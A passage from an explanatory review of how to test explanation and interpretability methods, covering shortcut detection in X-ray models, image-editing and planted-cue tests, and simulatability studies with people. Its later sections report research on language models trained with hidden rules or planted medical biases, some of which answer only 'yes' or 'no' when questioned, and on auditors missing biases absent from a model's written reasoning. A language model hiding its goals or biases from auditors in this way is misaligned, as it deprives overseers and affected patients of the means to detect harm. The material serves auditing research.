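Finding the pattern took a radiologist who could recognise it, and an auditor may easily miss a rare group of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method that clusters images by the model's internal activity and looks for clusters with many errors. It worked for pneumothorax, where 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error one. It found little on X-rays of bones and joints.

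### Editing the image

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the chest drain. A model that relies on signs of the disease should now predict "no pneumothorax", while the prediction of a model that relies on the drain should stay the same.

Real images that show a drain but no pneumothorax are scarce. Pérez-García and colleagues had only 16 in their test set, which would leave a margin of error of up to about 25 percentage points. Editing gave them 628. But image generators also learn that drains and pneumothoraces go together, and an earlier editing method tended to remove both. The team therefore marked one area that the generator had to change and another that it had to leave alone.

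A similar set of Covid-19 images omits signs of the disease but keeps text markers and other traces of the hospital. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. Training made the comparison models less likely to rely on the shortcut.

| Model | Original test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, suspect model | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, comparison model | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Covid-19, suspect model | 99.1 | 5.5 |
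| Covid-19, comparison model | 74.4 | 76.0 |

The suspect models kept predicting diseases that the editing had removed. The comparison models make this convincing, because poor editing should have affected them too. They are not a perfect control, since an editing flaw could affect one model and not another, and the comparison model for pneumothorax still lost 12 points. But such a flaw is unlikely to explain a fall from 93 to 18 percent.

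Someone still had to suspect the drain before testing it, and outline it on the images. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a free tool that adds a finding to an X-ray from a written instruction alone, such as "right upper lobe mass". It takes under two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Two radiologists judged 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real X-rays for comparison.

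When Cooke and colleagues used an editing tool to add one disease to normal X-rays, the four diagnostic models they tested also changed their predictions for other diseases. They conclude that the models probably use one disease as a shortcut for another. But the tool often added an enlarged heart by mistake, in 35 to 50 percent of images for most instructions and 92 percent when instructed to add fluid in the lungs. A model that then reported an enlarged heart may have been right. The conclusion is safer for a condition such as hernia, which the tool seldom added by mistake.

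Simpler edits, such as covering a patch with grey, avoid this problem but look less like real X-rays. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results can depend on the size of the patch, what replaces it, and whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can probably find a version of the test that supports the reading they prefer.

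Even a careful edit tests only the model, and a reviewer may also want to know whether the heat map was right. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography models, separately tests whether the maps locate the cancer better than chance, whether they mark the pixels the classifier uses, and whether the classifier relies on the cancer at all.

### Planted cues

Researchers can also compare explanation methods on models with a planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, added hospital tags to X-rays and dog photographs. If a model relies on the tag, an ideal map marks only the tag, so they could score each method by how closely its maps matched this one.

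A high score is weak evidence unless the method is also tested on a model that ignores the cue. On tagged dog photographs, Guided BackProp scored 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag, the best of four methods, but it also scored 0.81 on the same photographs for a model that ignored the tag. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. A reviewer who tested only the model that relied on the tag would have credited both methods with detecting that reliance, although they mark the tag for either model. Measuring such false alarms requires training a second, normal model.

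Planted cues are also easier to find than natural ones in some ways, since the researcher knows what to look for and can make the cue as obvious as needed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the method of planting matters too. They re-examined language models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. Some of these models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons. If an auditor learns nothing by questioning such a model, that does not show that questioning fails on ordinary models.

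Wang and colleagues then planted biases in a medical setting, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. They included matched questions that did not mention the patient's group, to make sure the models were responding to the group and not choosing low doses for everyone. Among models with the racial bias, one interpretability tool found more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it found less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a tool's success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that a model picks up in normal training.

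### What could people have guessed?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a simulatability test in which only help from the explanations would count. Their 32 students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or people's incomes:

- Students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, and only the improvement counted.
- The models were wrong on half of the items, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct answers.
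- In one version of the test, the explanations came from different items, because some explanations state the model's output.
- Students had to answer every item, so that a method could not look good by helping with only a few.

With these controls, most of the five methods had no clear effect. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71 percent. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points, from 63 percent. Even these two results are uncertain, because neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the paper's twenty such comparisons. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the students would answer correctly, so a developer cannot replace the test with a satisfaction survey.

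Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model was more accurate. As a placebo, some people were given random numbers presented as explanations. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for people who saw random numbers and the 50 percent expected from guessing. On one version of the data, people who saw random numbers chose correctly 60.2 percent of the time.

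Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, which was often the right choice. Whatever the reason, the placebo group is a better baseline than a coin toss, and using it lowers SHAP's apparent benefit from about 12 points to 7.

Language models are cheaper participants than people, but studies that use them need additional controls. Researchers sometimes replace class names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0" so that the participant model can't solve the task on its own. Poché and colleagues tested this safeguard with an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which class. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the explained model worked. They recommend including an explanation like this as a baseline and using more items that the explained model gets wrong.

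### Models that people would not predict

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is valid. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that it distorts simulatability tests when the model is good. People can then predict the model's outputs from their own beliefs, so an explanation method that simply does not change those beliefs will look helpful.

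They used models that answer questions by marking words in a Wikipedia passage. One model was fairly accurate, and they trained another to mark the first appearance of the question's last word, an answer that is usually wrong and that nobody would expect. They also changed some passages by adding sentences that tend to mislead models but not people. The table shows the percentage of the time people predicted the model's answer.

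| Model | Passage | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Original | 45 | 79 | 84 |
| Accurate | With misleading sentence | 38 | 49 | 52 |
| Inaccurate | Original | 16 | 69 | 58 |
| Inaccurate | With misleading sentence | 12 | 72 | 63 |

Integrated Gradients would have looked better in a study with only the accurate model, but with the inaccurate model the plain gradient did better by 9 to 11 points. People who saw no explanation did not learn the inaccurate model's rule, even though they saw its answer after every question. They gave the correct answer to 48 percent of the original questions and the model's answer to 16 percent.

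The ranking also changed in another task, where people saw explanations of two models and chose the better one. When one model was accurate and the other used the last-word rule, people chose correctly 95 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89 percent with the gradient, a difference that could be due to chance. When the other model was instead a mediocre one that made more believable mistakes, they chose correctly 52 percent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 85 percent with the gradient.

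These controls show which method helps people when they can't rely on their beliefs, but not which method is more faithful. Participants often complained that Integrated Gradients highlighted irrelevant words, but the model may have used those words. González and colleagues, unlike Hase and Bansal, also showed people explanations for the same passages they were tested on. Only ten or so words were highlighted, so some people may have found the answer among them without learning anything about the model. González and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that nobody could learn an unfamiliar model's behaviour from a few examples.

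### Testing from outside

Which of these tests a reviewer can run depends mostly on access to the model.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Listing rival readings | The explanation | Which reading is right |
| Comparing groups of cases | Past outputs and labelled cases | Whether the feature itself causes the difference |
| Editing inputs | Permission to run the model on new inputs | Whether the model responded to the feature or to a flaw in the edit |
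| Simulatability test | Outputs, explanations and participants | Whether the explanation is faithful |
| Randomization check, or steering a model through a verbalizer's text | The model's weights | Whether every detail of the explanation is right |
| Planting a cue | The means to train models | Whether the method would find a natural flaw |

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and run the model again, which an outside auditor can do if they can submit inputs. This is very easy for a loan model, where the auditor alters one number on an application. Changing an X-ray requires editing software and someone qualified to check the results.

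An auditor who can't see a model's weights is at a greater disadvantage with some flaws than with others. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate 163 models with planted medical biases by questioning them and reading their reasoning. Adding tools that read or alter the models' internal activity helped it find a racial bias, but a tool that steered models towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding an age bias. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. An outside auditor should therefore worry most about biases that affect a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

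A clinician usually can't run the model on edited images, but can write down expectations, list rival readings and record mistakes. To test the drain reading, the clinician would note for every confirmed pneumothorax whether there was a drain and whether the model found the disease. Suppose the model finds 90 percent of pneumothoraces with drains and 60 percent of those without. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference requires about 30 cases of each kind. If only one case in five lacks a drain, that means recording about 150 pneumothoraces. A hospital could reasonably do this, but it isn't practical for a doctor deciding whether to believe the heat map on the screen.
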